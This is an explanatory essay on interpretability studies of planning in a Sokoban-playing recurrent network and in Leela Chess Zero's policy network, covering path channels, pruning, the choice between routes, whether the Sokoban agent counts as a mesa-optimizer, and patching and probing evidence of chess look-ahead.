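Taufeeque and colleagues looked for separate values for competing plans and found no sign of them at individual squares. Probes could read the network's overall value estimate from the whole board, explaining at least 98% of its variation. The researchers suspect that these probes mainly tracked the number of squares the agent still had to cross, since each step reduces the reward. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. They concluded,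 with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

Another limitation is that Bush and colleagues decided in advance which concepts to look for, and assumed that the network stores them square by square in a form that a linear probe can read. Their success shows that this was a good guess, and they also checked some alternatives. For example, probes for the direction in which the agent leaves a square did somewhat worse. But the network may also plan with concepts that no one has thought of, and the probes would not reveal them.

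The edits also changed only routes. In the levels with a short and a long route, the agent puts every box on a target either way, and no one altered the network's representation of where the targets are or of what counts as a finished level. Retargeting the agent would require changing where it tries to put a box.

The edits seem to have left the agent's aim intact. In most cases where Taufeeque and colleagues had imposed a poor plan, the network formed a better one as soon as they stopped editing. In a nearly empty level, they made the agent take the first four steps of a roundabout route. On the fifth step, it switched to a shorter route to the target.

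## How does the Sokoban network build, prune and choose a plan?

Bush and colleagues' probes showed that routes grow from boxes and targets and sometimes vanish, but not what causes these changes. Finding the causes requires tracing how the network computes its activations at each tick from those at the previous one. Taufeeque and colleagues did this for a large part of the network in their second study of the Sokoban agent.

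Most of that arithmetic consists of applying kernels, which are small grids of weights, usually 3×3 in this network, that compute a square's new value from the old values on that square and its eight neighbours. The network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board. If a kernel's only large weight is the one for the left neighbour, every square takes the value of the square to its left, and the whole pattern moves one square to the right.

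The researchers also tried several popular interpretability methods, including automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations down into simpler parts). None worked well here, so they mostly inspected channels and kernels directly and tested their interpretations by intervening on the network.

### Channels that hold the plan

Besides its cell state, each ConvLSTM layer has a hidden state of 32 channels, which it outputs and then takes as input at the next tick. The three layers have 96 of these channels in total.

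The plan turns out to depend mainly on the hidden state. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average value at the start of every move, performance fell by 21%. The same replacement in the hidden state left the network unable to solve a single level. They could therefore simplify the update of each value to

h = o × tanh(μ + i × j)

Here h is the new value in the hidden state, μ is the average contribution of the old cell state, and tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The network computes i, j and o by applying kernels to the board, the layer below and the layer's own previous hidden state. Both i and o lie between −1 and 1, while j lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much i contributes. A strongly negative input pushes j towards 0, which shuts off the contribution of i.

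Many of the 96 channels represent future moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. In the simplest kind, each channel represents moves in one direction, either for boxes or for the agent. A high value at a square means that a box, or the agent, will move in that direction when it is on that square. A row of high values in a "box right" channel therefore represents a series of pushes to the right. In some channels, a strongly negative value indicates the move instead.

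| Group | Channels | What the values describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | 20 | the direction in which a box will leave each square |
| Agent movement | 10 | the direction in which the agent will leave each square |
| Combined path | 29 | planned moves in several directions at once |
| Next action | 8 | the move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | mainly the targets, sometimes also boxes or the agent |
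| Unlabelled | 21 | nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The patterns in many channels are shifted a square or two relative to the board, so the researchers had to work out each channel's shift before comparing its values with what happened in the game.

Seven of the twenty box channels and one of the ten agent channels are long-term, and mostly describe moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The others are short-term and cover roughly the next ten steps. The network needs both kinds because a box may cross the same square twice. If a box has to move right from a square now, and a box has to move down from that square twenty moves later, a single map with one arrow per square could not hold both directions.

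The network keeps the later push in a long-term "down" channel, which continually feeds into a short-term "down" channel. Until the agent pushes right, the short-term "right" channel sends a large negative input to valve j of the short-term "down" channel, which keeps the valve shut. After that push, the input disappears, the valve opens and the later push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

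### Starting and extending a path

The encoder, which processes the image of the board, produces the first pieces of a path. It contains only linear operations, so the researchers could multiply its layers and the kernels that follow them into a single kernel from the image to each channel. These combined kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent a few squares away. For a "box right" channel, the kernel raises the values on squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target, which marks the first pushes a box could make and the last pushes that could bring a box onto the target.

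Plan-extension kernels then lengthen both pieces. A forward kernel for "box right" raises a square's value if the square to its left has a high value, because a box pushed right from there lands on this square and may be pushed right again. A backward kernel uses the square to the right. For example, if the plan needs a box to be pushed right from square 5, one way to get it there is to push it right from square 4.

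Those kernels only make straight paths. Turn kernels link channels for different directions, so a planned push to the right from one square can start a chain of downward pushes from the next. Turn kernels have smaller weights, so a chain usually continues straight and turns only when the straight extension stops.

Each use of a 3×3 kernel can extend a path by only one square, but several channels in different layers represent the same direction. The network can therefore pass a path from layer to layer and extend it by several squares before each move. On one 20×20 board, paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

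The extension kernels alone would carry a path through walls and beyond the target. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative contributions at walls, at targets and next to boxes. In one "box right" channel, these contributions counteracted the extension kernels' spillover onto the squares of the box and the target.

### Pruning dead ends and choosing between paths

An obstacle can erase a path as well as stop it. If the obstacle's negative contribution is large enough, the last square of the path becomes negative, and the extension kernels spread that negative value just as they spread positive ones. Because the network has both forward and backward kernels, a negative value at either end can spread along the whole path.

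This step resembles backtracking in classical search, where a program abandons a failed route and returns to the last junction, but the network keeps no list of junctions. The weaker alternative at a junction can strengthen once the negative values have weakened the path that was suppressing it.

The small maze network in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the project that led to the Sokoban research, also used negative values to rule out squares. Its mazes had only one route between any two squares, but a Sokoban board may have several good routes, so the Sokoban network also needs a way to choose between them.

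The network chooses a direction through competition between its short-term box channels. The kernels connecting channels for different directions are weighted so that a high value in one channel lowers the others on the same square. A small initial advantage therefore grows until only one direction remains (winner-takes-all). Long-term channels don't compete this way, so the network can store a later push without interference from the next one.

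The network usually chooses the route that connects a box to a target first. This tends to be the shorter route, because paths grow square by square.

### A small board, tick by tick

The following example uses invented numbers and much simpler rules than the real network's. Squares 1, 2 and 3 form a row with a wall to the right of square 3. Squares 4, 5 and 6 form a column directly below square 2. The box is on square 1 and the target is on square 6, so the agent has to push the box right once and down three times. The agent can reach every square it needs to push from.

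The encoder puts a value of 1.0 in the "right" channel on square 1 and in the "down" channel on square 5. The agent can make the first push next to square 1, and a push from square 5 brings the box onto the target. At every tick, a path passes 0.8 of its value to the next square in a straight line. One tick after a path reaches a wall, the wall subtracts 1.0 from the path's last square. A square with a negative value then passes 0.8 of it back to the previous square. If two directions compete on the same square, the weaker falls to 0.1.

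| Tick | Right on 1 | Right on 2 | Right on 3 | Down on 2 | Down on 4 | Down on 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

At tick 2, the path from the box reaches square 2 and the path from the target reaches square 4. At tick 3, the path from the target also reaches square 2, with a strength of about 0.6. The "right" value there is higher, at 0.8, so the plan is still to push the box towards the wall.

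The wall then makes the "right" value on square 3 negative. At tick 5, this lowers the "right" value on square 2 from 0.8 to 0.5. The path from the target still adds 0.6 to the "down" channel on that square, which is now enough to exceed the "right" value. By tick 6, the two paths have joined, and the plan is to push the box right from square 1 and then down from squares 2, 4 and 5.

In this example, a network without the negative values would keep the path into the wall, and one without the competition would keep both "right" and "down" high on square 2. Taufeeque and colleagues made the corresponding changes to the real network.

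### Removing the negative values and the competition

The pruning experiment used a winding 20×20 level with a single box. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could continue upwards or turn. It continued upwards because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned at a wall and ran into another one. The "box right" channel became strongly negative there by the fifth step, and the negative values spread back towards the junction. By the ninth step, the path had taken the other branch and joined the path from the box.

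The researchers then reran the network, replacing the negative values near the second wall with positive ones of the same size. The path no longer retreated, and the network tried to connect the two ends straight through the wall. In the slides for a talk on this work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the agent as ignoring the wall.

They repeated the intervention on a larger scale, using transitions from 512 levels. In each transition, a value on a path had fallen by more than half in one step after the value at a neighbouring square became negative. Making the neighbour's value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term channels.

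The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, including competition between directions and rules of thumb for avoiding pushes that make a level unsolvable. That is plausible, but they did not check it by filtering out those cases. The test also covers only falls that followed a negative neighbour, so it shows that negative values erase paths but does not measure what share of abandoned plans are abandoned for this reason.

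To test how paths compete, the researchers built a level in which a box could go right and then down, or down and then right, equally well. Both paths began with similar values, but over the first two steps the slightly stronger one took over and the other disappeared. When the researchers set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both paths stayed active. The result is clear for one pair of directions on one artificial board, and the negative weights between other pairs of channels suggest that they compete in the same way.

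### From a route to the next move

The network also has to work out where the agent should step to push a box along its route. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it and move down. The network has a kernel for this, which copies the contents of a "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel and shifts them up by one square. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which find the way from the agent to the box. As with box routes, negative contributions stop these paths at the agent and at the box.

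To pick the next move, four of the network's eight next-action channels, one for each direction, combine the agent's planned path with a signal that marks the agent's current square. The strongest remaining value represents the planned move on that square. The network takes the maximum over the board and spreads it across all squares of the other four next-action channels, and the output layers read the move from those.

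After the move, the new image of the board shows the box or the agent in a different place. Kernels from the encoder respond to the new position with the opposite sign to the plan, which deletes the step the agent has just completed. In the small example, this would erase "right" on square 1 after the first push and leave the three downward pushes in place.

### Do the labels hold up?

The researchers named the channels by inspecting them, so they then tested the names. They first used regression to predict each channel's values from 17 features of every square. Five features describe the current board, such as whether the square holds a box, and twelve describe future pushes, future steps and the next action. For box channels, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.66 with all 17 features and 0.21 with only the five that describe the board. These channels therefore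 mostly reflect information about the future that the network had to work out.

The division of channels into groups is less clear. The unlabelled channels reached a correlation of 0.40, close to the 0.48 for the combined path channels and well above the 0.16 for the current board alone. Some of the 21 unlabelled channels may therefore contain parts of the plan that the researchers did not recognise.

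They next tested whether the network needs the stored plan. Before each move, they cleared what a group of channels had carried over. The intact network solves 76.6% of the medium levels they used.

| Channels cleared | Number | Fall in solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Clearing 37 random path channels did four times as much damage as clearing the 37 other channels. The small effect of clearing the other channels means that the network has less need to remember their contents, not that they are unimportant, since it can read the positions of the targets off the new image and has to recompute the next action anyway. The network still solved many levels after losing all its stored paths, which makes sense because it has three ticks before every move in which to start a new plan.

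The most direct test was to write a different move into the channels and see whether the agent made it. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and edits to the agent channels in 53.2%. The probes in the first study by Taufeeque and colleagues scored at best 82.5% and 20.7%, respectively.

The success rate more than doubled for the agent, but the gain over the probes was small for boxes, which suggests that the box probes had already found nearly the right activations.

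### When the board is too large

If the network builds paths with a repeated local rule, that rule should also work on boards larger than any in training. The ConvLSTM layers can process a board of any size, but the output layers accept only the original size. In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output layers, which have 0.8 million weights, with a 135-weight probe that predicts the next action from the top layer. On medium levels of the original size, the probe's move matched that of the original output layers 77.9% of the time.

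With this replacement, the network solved some much larger boards without retraining, though far less reliably than smaller ones. On levels from a public collection, it solved 64 of 484 that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions and 221 of 486 that were no larger than those in training.

The network also failed on some very simple levels. In one type, the only route zigzags through an n×n board. The network solved these levels up to n = 15 but failed from n = 16 onwards, however much thinking time it had.

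The second study found the reason in the path channels, whose values fade as a path gets longer. On a 40×40 version of the winding level, the plan disappeared after 10 to 15 squares. Boxes and targets were never far apart in training, so the kernels only needed to be strong enough for short distances.

Based on this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to fix the problem by multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state, which include the plan-extension kernels, by a constant slightly above 1. With a factor of 1.2, paths faded more slowly, and the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. It also solved the 40×40 winding level, for which they report factors of 1.2 and 1.4. But a factor of 1.4 can be too large. In one run, the plan got stuck in a loop and couldn't backtrack, while the values on other squares changed chaotically.

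The repair is good evidence for the account, because it followed from a specific diagnosis and needed no new training. But the test was not perfectly targeted, because the researchers strengthened all the kernels that carry the hidden state forward. Scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. Even after the repair, paths fade again on still larger boards.

### A partial model of the game

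A planning program normally contains a transition model, a rule that gives the situation that follows each possible action. Nobody gave the Sokoban network one, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that its plan-extension kernels are part of one it learned.

The argument is that these kernels encode how an action changes a position. The forward kernel for "box right" links each square to the one on its right, where a push to the right would move a box. The backward kernel links each square to the one the box must have come from. The negative contributions at walls rule out pushes the game does not allow. Together, these mechanisms favour possible sequences of moves, including on boards the network has never seen.

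The kernels predict much less than a complete model would. A classical Sokoban program simulates a push by updating its copy of the whole board, then tries the next push on the updated board. The kernels instead extend a box's route across the current board. This works for a box in an empty room, but pushing one box can open or block the way for another. The kernels alone don't explain how the network accounts for such changes.

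The researchers also cite the deletion of completed steps as evidence that the network has learned a transition model. This evidence is weaker because the network deletes a step only after the new image shows that the move has happened. Extending a path before the box has moved is much closer to prediction.

### What the account leaves out

The kernels explain how paths avoid walls better than they explain how the network avoids blocking itself. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, for example, the network dropped a corridor route even though no wall blocked it, so something other than a collision must have weakened the route. The rules of thumb against unsolvable positions may be responsible, but the path-building mechanism doesn't explain how those rules detect such a position.

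Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how or when the network chooses to switch between boxes. The agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to a second and then returns to the first, which saves steps. They also saw the plan change for no apparent reason when they slightly altered an obstacle's shape or moved the agent one square, and the new plan was not always better.

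The researchers analyzed one trained network in detail and ran checks on four other training runs. They are fairly confident that any DRC(3,3) network trained on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning learns the same algorithm, but say they can't prove it. One of their reasons is that networks trained by different groups perform similarly and benefit from extra thinking time, though different algorithms could produce that result. Bush and colleagues found more specific evidence when they decoded routes that grew from boxes and targets in a network that another group had trained separately.

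## Does the Sokoban agent choose plans by the outcomes they reach?

The Sokoban network connects boxes to targets, drops routes that run into walls and chooses one direction when two conflict. Whether it also has a goal depends on what makes it choose one route over another. The target squares are the obvious first place to look for an explanation.

### What the targets do in the computation

A target starts a path towards the boxes and stops any path that reaches it. When the path from a target meets a path from a box, it strengthens the box's path, which helps that route prevail over competing routes. Routes that don't lead to a target aren't strengthened in this way.

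The network also keeps track of where the targets are. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their study of path channels, describes each of the eight entity channels. One is high on targets and low on boxes and the agent. Another marks boxes and targets that still have to be matched up. These channels largely repeat information from the board, since the current board alone predicts their values with an average correlation of 0.71, and adding the agent's future moves raises this only to 0.77. They therefore show little by the reading test, because the input already shows every target.

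Some path channels also depend on targets. One long-term "box right" channel responds to pushes that end on a target, and its values are highest near the target. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, as long as the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain this tendency, but a network that steers its search towards targets uses them for more than starting and stopping paths.

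### Path activations as a kind of value

The researchers argue that the path activations resemble a value function as well as a plan. The closest standard notion is the action value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. If the action earns reward r and leads to state s′, then

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.97 for this agent. The formula passes value from a state back to the states that lead to it.

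In the network, the "state" is roughly a box on a particular square, and the "action" is a push in one direction. A high activation favours that push. A wall weakens the activations along the path that leads to it, much as a bad result lowers the value of the moves before it. On each square, the network chooses the direction with the strongest activation. Like a value function, the activations therefore determine which routes the network abandons and which it follows.

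Taufeeque and colleagues also report several differences from ordinary search:

| | Action values in ordinary search | Path activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they evaluate | a move in a complete game state | a push from one square, with each box treated separately |
| How value spreads | from later states to earlier ones | in both directions along a path |
| Relation to the plan | they rank the available moves | they also store the plan |
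| Number of versions | usually one | one in each layer |
| Cost of each step | included | not included |

The spread in both directions is the oddest of these, because in the formula for Q a state's value depends only on future reward. In the network, a strong start to a path also strengthens its later squares. A route's effective value is whatever the activations settle to after the kernels have passed them back and forth, not a single score that the network calculates and stores.

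The comparison with a value function is therefore useful but inexact. An activation can be high because the path leads to a target, but also because it started high at a box or some rule of thumb added to it, and those last two reasons don't concern the outcome.

### Why do short routes win?

This agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, and discounting made later rewards worth less. Suppose one box is left, and placing it earns 11 points, 1 for the box and 10 for completing the level. A 10-step route is then worth about 7.5 points and a 14-step route about 6.2, after step penalties and discounting. A value function that matched the training reward would have to reflect this difference.

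According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path activations don't capture the length of the plan at all. Paths grow from both ends, and the agent usually takes the shorter route because its two halves meet first. Suppose two routes cover 6 and 10 squares, and each grows by one square per tick from each end. The short route is complete after three ticks and may then suppress the long one, which needs five. But if something delayed the short route by three ticks, the long one would be complete first.

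In an appendix, the researchers exploit this dependence on timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes. This result distinguishes an agent that measures routes from one that takes the first complete route. In ordinary play, both would usually choose the shorter route, so an observer might think either was trying to save steps. Only the second should be easy to fool by changing which route connects first.

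Other observations fit this account. In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally long paths to a box. The agent took three steps to the right, walked back to the start and then went left. An agent that compared the remaining distances would have kept going right, because that path was shorter after the first three steps. In another level, six extra thinking steps led the agent to a less efficient solution than it had found without them. Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes kept its old plan when a shorter route opened up.

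In a harder case, the agent abandoned an imposed detour for a shorter route in a nearly empty level as soon as the editing stopped. It could have switched without comparing the routes' lengths. The box had moved by then, so new paths could grow from its new position, and the direct one would again connect first. The researchers had also edited only the square the box was on, which left the rest of the old plan weakly supported.

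Path length can still matter on very large boards, because path activations fade with distance. A long path can therefore be weaker than a short one even before they compete. This fading acts a little like a discount, but it comes from the strength of the kernels and doesn't correspond to the penalty of 0.1 per step.

### What the value output adds

The network has an output that estimates future reward, which training uses to judge whether the agent is doing better or worse than expected. If the path activations leave out the penalty for each step, this output has to account for it another way. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels.

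In the researchers' first study, the value probes worked almost as well when given only the average of each channel over the board, still explaining 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation in the value estimate. An average keeps the number of active squares but discards their positions, so a count is nearly enough to predict the estimate. The count could also include empty targets, which would help to predict the points still to be won. The researchers did not test the counting explanation by changing the number of active squares and observing the estimate.

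The value output is a poor candidate for the agent's goal because the network computes it after the last tick, alongside the next move, and doesn't feed it back into the plan. If the counting explanation is right, the value estimate depends on a plan the network has already made. The corridor planner, in contrast, scored each route before choosing one.

### Is this network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The word "agentic" distinguishes their example from earlier work by Oswald and colleagues, who argued that transformers learn to solve small regression problems internally. Solving those problems may be optimization, but it hardly involves acting in a world. Taufeeque and colleagues say they have identified both an internal planning process and a learned value function in the Sokoban network, and that the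 value function differs from the training reward in harmless ways.

Before most of this evidence existed, *Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 post about work at the research organisation FAR AI, presented the network as the first clear-cut mesa-optimizer available for study, mainly because of how it behaved when it had extra time. One reader asked how anyone knew that the network used the time to plan. It might only be extracting more complicated features from the current board, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an internal search. Later work has shown that the network does use the extra time to plan, by extending and repairing routes, but it is less clear whether this counts as search.

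The researchers have used more than one definition of search. The definition in their first study required choosing the plan with the highest predicted value, and they doubted that the network does this. In the slides for their later talk, an algorithm only has to consider many plans and pick the best by some criterion. Competition between path activations meets the second definition much more easily than the first, so their change of verdict reflects a more lenient test as well as new evidence from the weights. In the same slides, they call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer but say it has only "sort of a value function".

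There is still a good case for the label. The network builds candidate routes, including some it never uses. It weakens those that fail and lets the others compete, favouring routes that connect a box to a target. It does this even for arrangements of walls, boxes and targets that were not in its training. A table of reactions, like the first network in the corridor, does nothing comparable.

The evidence is weakest for the objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require the system to represent explicitly. An ordinary Sokoban program contains a goal test, a routine that checks whether every box is on a target in any given position. A programmer can replace it with a routine that checks whether every box is in a corner, and the same search will then look for ways to put the boxes in corners. Nobody has isolated such a routine in the network. Researchers have instead found a set of rules for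 where paths start, where they stop and how they strengthen one another.

The network may have no objective beyond those rules. A thermostat without a dial can be built so that a strip of metal bends and breaks the circuit at 20 degrees. It keeps the room at 20 degrees as reliably as an adjustable one, but no part of it stores the number 20 separately from the switch. The Sokoban network could similarly have "boxes belong on targets" built into the kernels that do the planning, with no separate representation of that goal.

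The goal test in an ordinary program is also fixed until someone rewrites it, so a fixed objective doesn't settle whether the agent chooses plans by their outcomes. The important difference is that the program applies its test to the position a plan would lead to, while the Sokoban network seems to check routes one at a time. The first study describes a level where this goes wrong and the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Each route is fine by itself, but together they can't finish the level. The researchers call this Sussman's anomaly, after a classic problem for planning programs that work on parts of a goal separately.

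One level isn't enough to show that the network never considers the whole outcome. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, their agent did resolve a conflict between two routes to the same target. It may have checked the final position, or one route may have suppressed the other near the target.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* raises a similar doubt about a simpler network. It describes its maze network as technically a learned optimizer, since the network can connect any two points, but says the network's range of goals is too limited to teach us much about more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network solves a far harder problem, but its known goals are hardly more varied. The targets can be anywhere on the board, but the task is always to bring boxes to them.

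On the evidence so far, the agent can fairly be called a "mesa-optimizer" if competition between partly built routes counts as search and a rule spread over the kernels counts as an objective. Under the stricter reading, the objective must be explicitly represented, and the researchers have shown planning but not an objective of that kind. The 2025 claim seems to have drawn no published reply. A commenter on the 2024 post doubted that the network would behave as a utility maximizer, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't require that.

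### Could someone give the agent a new target?

Taufeeque and colleagues hope that if language-model agents also search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct the agents' goals. The obvious way to test goal correction in Sokoban is to edit the target channels and see whether the agent pushes a box to an unmarked square. Their study doesn't include this experiment, and no later work seems to.

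The closest evidence comes from a channel in the second layer that combines information about boxes, targets and the agent's future positions. Ablating it changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels. This doesn't show that the channel specifies a destination, because removing information about boxes could be just as disruptive.

The first study came closer to redirecting the agent, although only between real targets. The researchers trained a probe to find the target that would receive the next box, with an F1 of 0.54, and used it to edit the network's activations. The agent's next action changed as intended in 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% when they counted the best of several alternatives. Edits to box routes worked far more often than these edits to the next target.

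This could mean that the network has no separate record of its next target and that the choice follows from the routes. But the probe wasn't very accurate, and the edits left contradictory information on other squares. The researchers suggest that this contradictory information caused some of the failures.

Editing the target channels might fail for a similar reason. Even if someone moved a target in all eight entity channels, the encoder would still start paths from the target's real position at every tick. A fair test would also change the encoder's contributions, without supplying any part of the route. The network would pass the retargeting test if boxes then reached the false target from many starting positions, by routes the network computed itself.

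Even a successful edit would be a limited result, because adding an extra target to the image would presumably have the same effect. As with the cheese in the maze, the edit might only make the network detect a target where there is none, without changing the rule that boxes belong on targets.

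## What is the evidence that Leela's chess network looks ahead?

Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without this search, giving it only the current position and a single pass through its layers.

The network plays well even without the search. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network this way reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

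### One list of activations per square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives about 95 million for the same network. A transformer language model keeps a separate list of activations for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and keeps 768 activations for it.

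Each layer first passes information between squares through 24 attention heads, then processes each square separately. Each head computes an attention entry for every ordered pair of squares, which controls the flow of information between them. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries per head and about 1.5 million across the network's 360 heads. The entries change with the chess position, so the same head can connect different squares in different games.

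After the last layer, the network scores each possible move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. It then discards illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on this family of networks, explains that the design reflects the "from-to" structure of chess moves. This design led Jenner and colleagues to hypothesize that if the network stores information about its next move in the activations on that move's squares, it might store information about later moves on their squares too.

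The original network receives the current position and the seven before it. The researchers wanted to alter positions and would have had to invent a history for each one, so they fine-tuned a copy to work from the current position alone. The copy played as well as the original.

### Learning to predict a search

The maze and Sokoban agents learned from reward. This Leela network learned by imitation, from games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with the help of the tree search. Sandmann and colleagues describe how that search works. It starts from the current position and repeatedly follows a line of moves to a new position, which the network evaluates. At each position s along the way, it follows the move a with the highest value of

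Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through move a from position s, and P(s, a) is the probability that the policy output gives that move. N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from s, and c grows slowly with the number of visits. The search therefore mostly visits moves that have turned out well, but it also tries moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely visited.

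The policy output learns to predict each move's share of the visits from the starting position. If a search made 800 visits, 600 of them to one move, the target for that move would be 0.75. The value output learns to predict whether the game ended in a win, a draw or a loss.

Training thus pushes the network to produce in one pass what a look-ahead program found by examining many positions. Learning to look ahead would help with this, as would learning many patterns that usually accompany good moves. The training targets contain only each move's share of the search's visits, not the lines the search examined, so they don't show the network how to look ahead.

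### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Even good human players choose many moves without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where calculation seemed necessary. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles taken from real games. Each has a single winning move and a recorded principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. The researchers counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

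In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The knight move seems to just lose a piece unless one considers the rook move that follows.

The researchers kept a puzzle only if a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, assigned each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less, while the full network assigned each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which selects puzzles with an obvious reply. This left about 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set.

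This filter is reasonable because researchers have to know which future moves to look for, and they can't learn this from a puzzle that Leela fails. But the results can't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. The filter also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved.

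### The square of a move not yet played

The researchers made the altered positions for activation patching by generating a few hundred candidates per puzzle, each with a pawn added or removed or another piece moved. They kept the candidates that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network, then used the one that affected the weak network least. Such a change should mostly leave simple rules of thumb unaffected.

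In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6. The rook gives mate on the h-file, so what stands on h6 can determine whether the mate works.

The researchers then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the altered position into the original. In the knight puzzle, copying h6 had the largest effect in early layers, which makes sense because the two positions differ there. In late layers, the largest effect came from copying g6, where the knight lands, because the network computes the move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, it came from copying h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

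The same pattern appears in the averages over all puzzles. The researchers measured the effect in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds by 1.88. Patching whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

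If the winning move starts with a probability of 50%, its odds are 1 to 1. A fall of 1.88 in the log odds multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.15, so the probability drops to 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%. A fall of 0.55 would leave it at 37%.

The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is a little surprising if the network plays through the line move by move. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse.

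Patching does not rule out the possibility that a square like h4 matters because of something about the current board, such as a weakness near the king, rather than because the network represents a rook arriving there. The attention heads provide better evidence on this point.

### From h4 back to g6

When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. It often passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, which would be from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the entry for this connection was the largest of the head's 4,096 entries.

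The researchers set this one entry to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together did much less damage. This is a remarkably large effect for one number out of 1.5 million, and the information flows in the direction look-ahead requires, from the later move to the choice of the earlier one. In most puzzles, though, the effect was smaller, so if the network looks ahead in those puzzles, L12H12 can't be the only route.

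Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows the knight's moves, 27 that follow the bishop's and 29 that follow the rook's. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from passing information out of the square where the rook would land. They left the connection to the rook's current square intact so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move would have consequences to compute.

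In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the best answer to the objection about h4, because the rook isn't on its future square yet. The lines it would control from there matter only if the network takes into account that a rook could move there.

### Reading the third move

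Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It takes the first move's target square as given and assigns every square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

where h_y and h₁ stand for the 768 activations on square y and on the first move's target. The learned matrices U and V reduce each list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The probe picks the square with the highest score. In the knight puzzle, it would start from g6 and should pick h4.

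On puzzles held back from training, the probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. A second probe of the same form uses the predicted target to predict which square the piece comes from.

The probe's accuracy is also partly due to the choice of puzzles. If the opponent had several good replies, the third move would depend on which one was played, and no probe could predict it this well.

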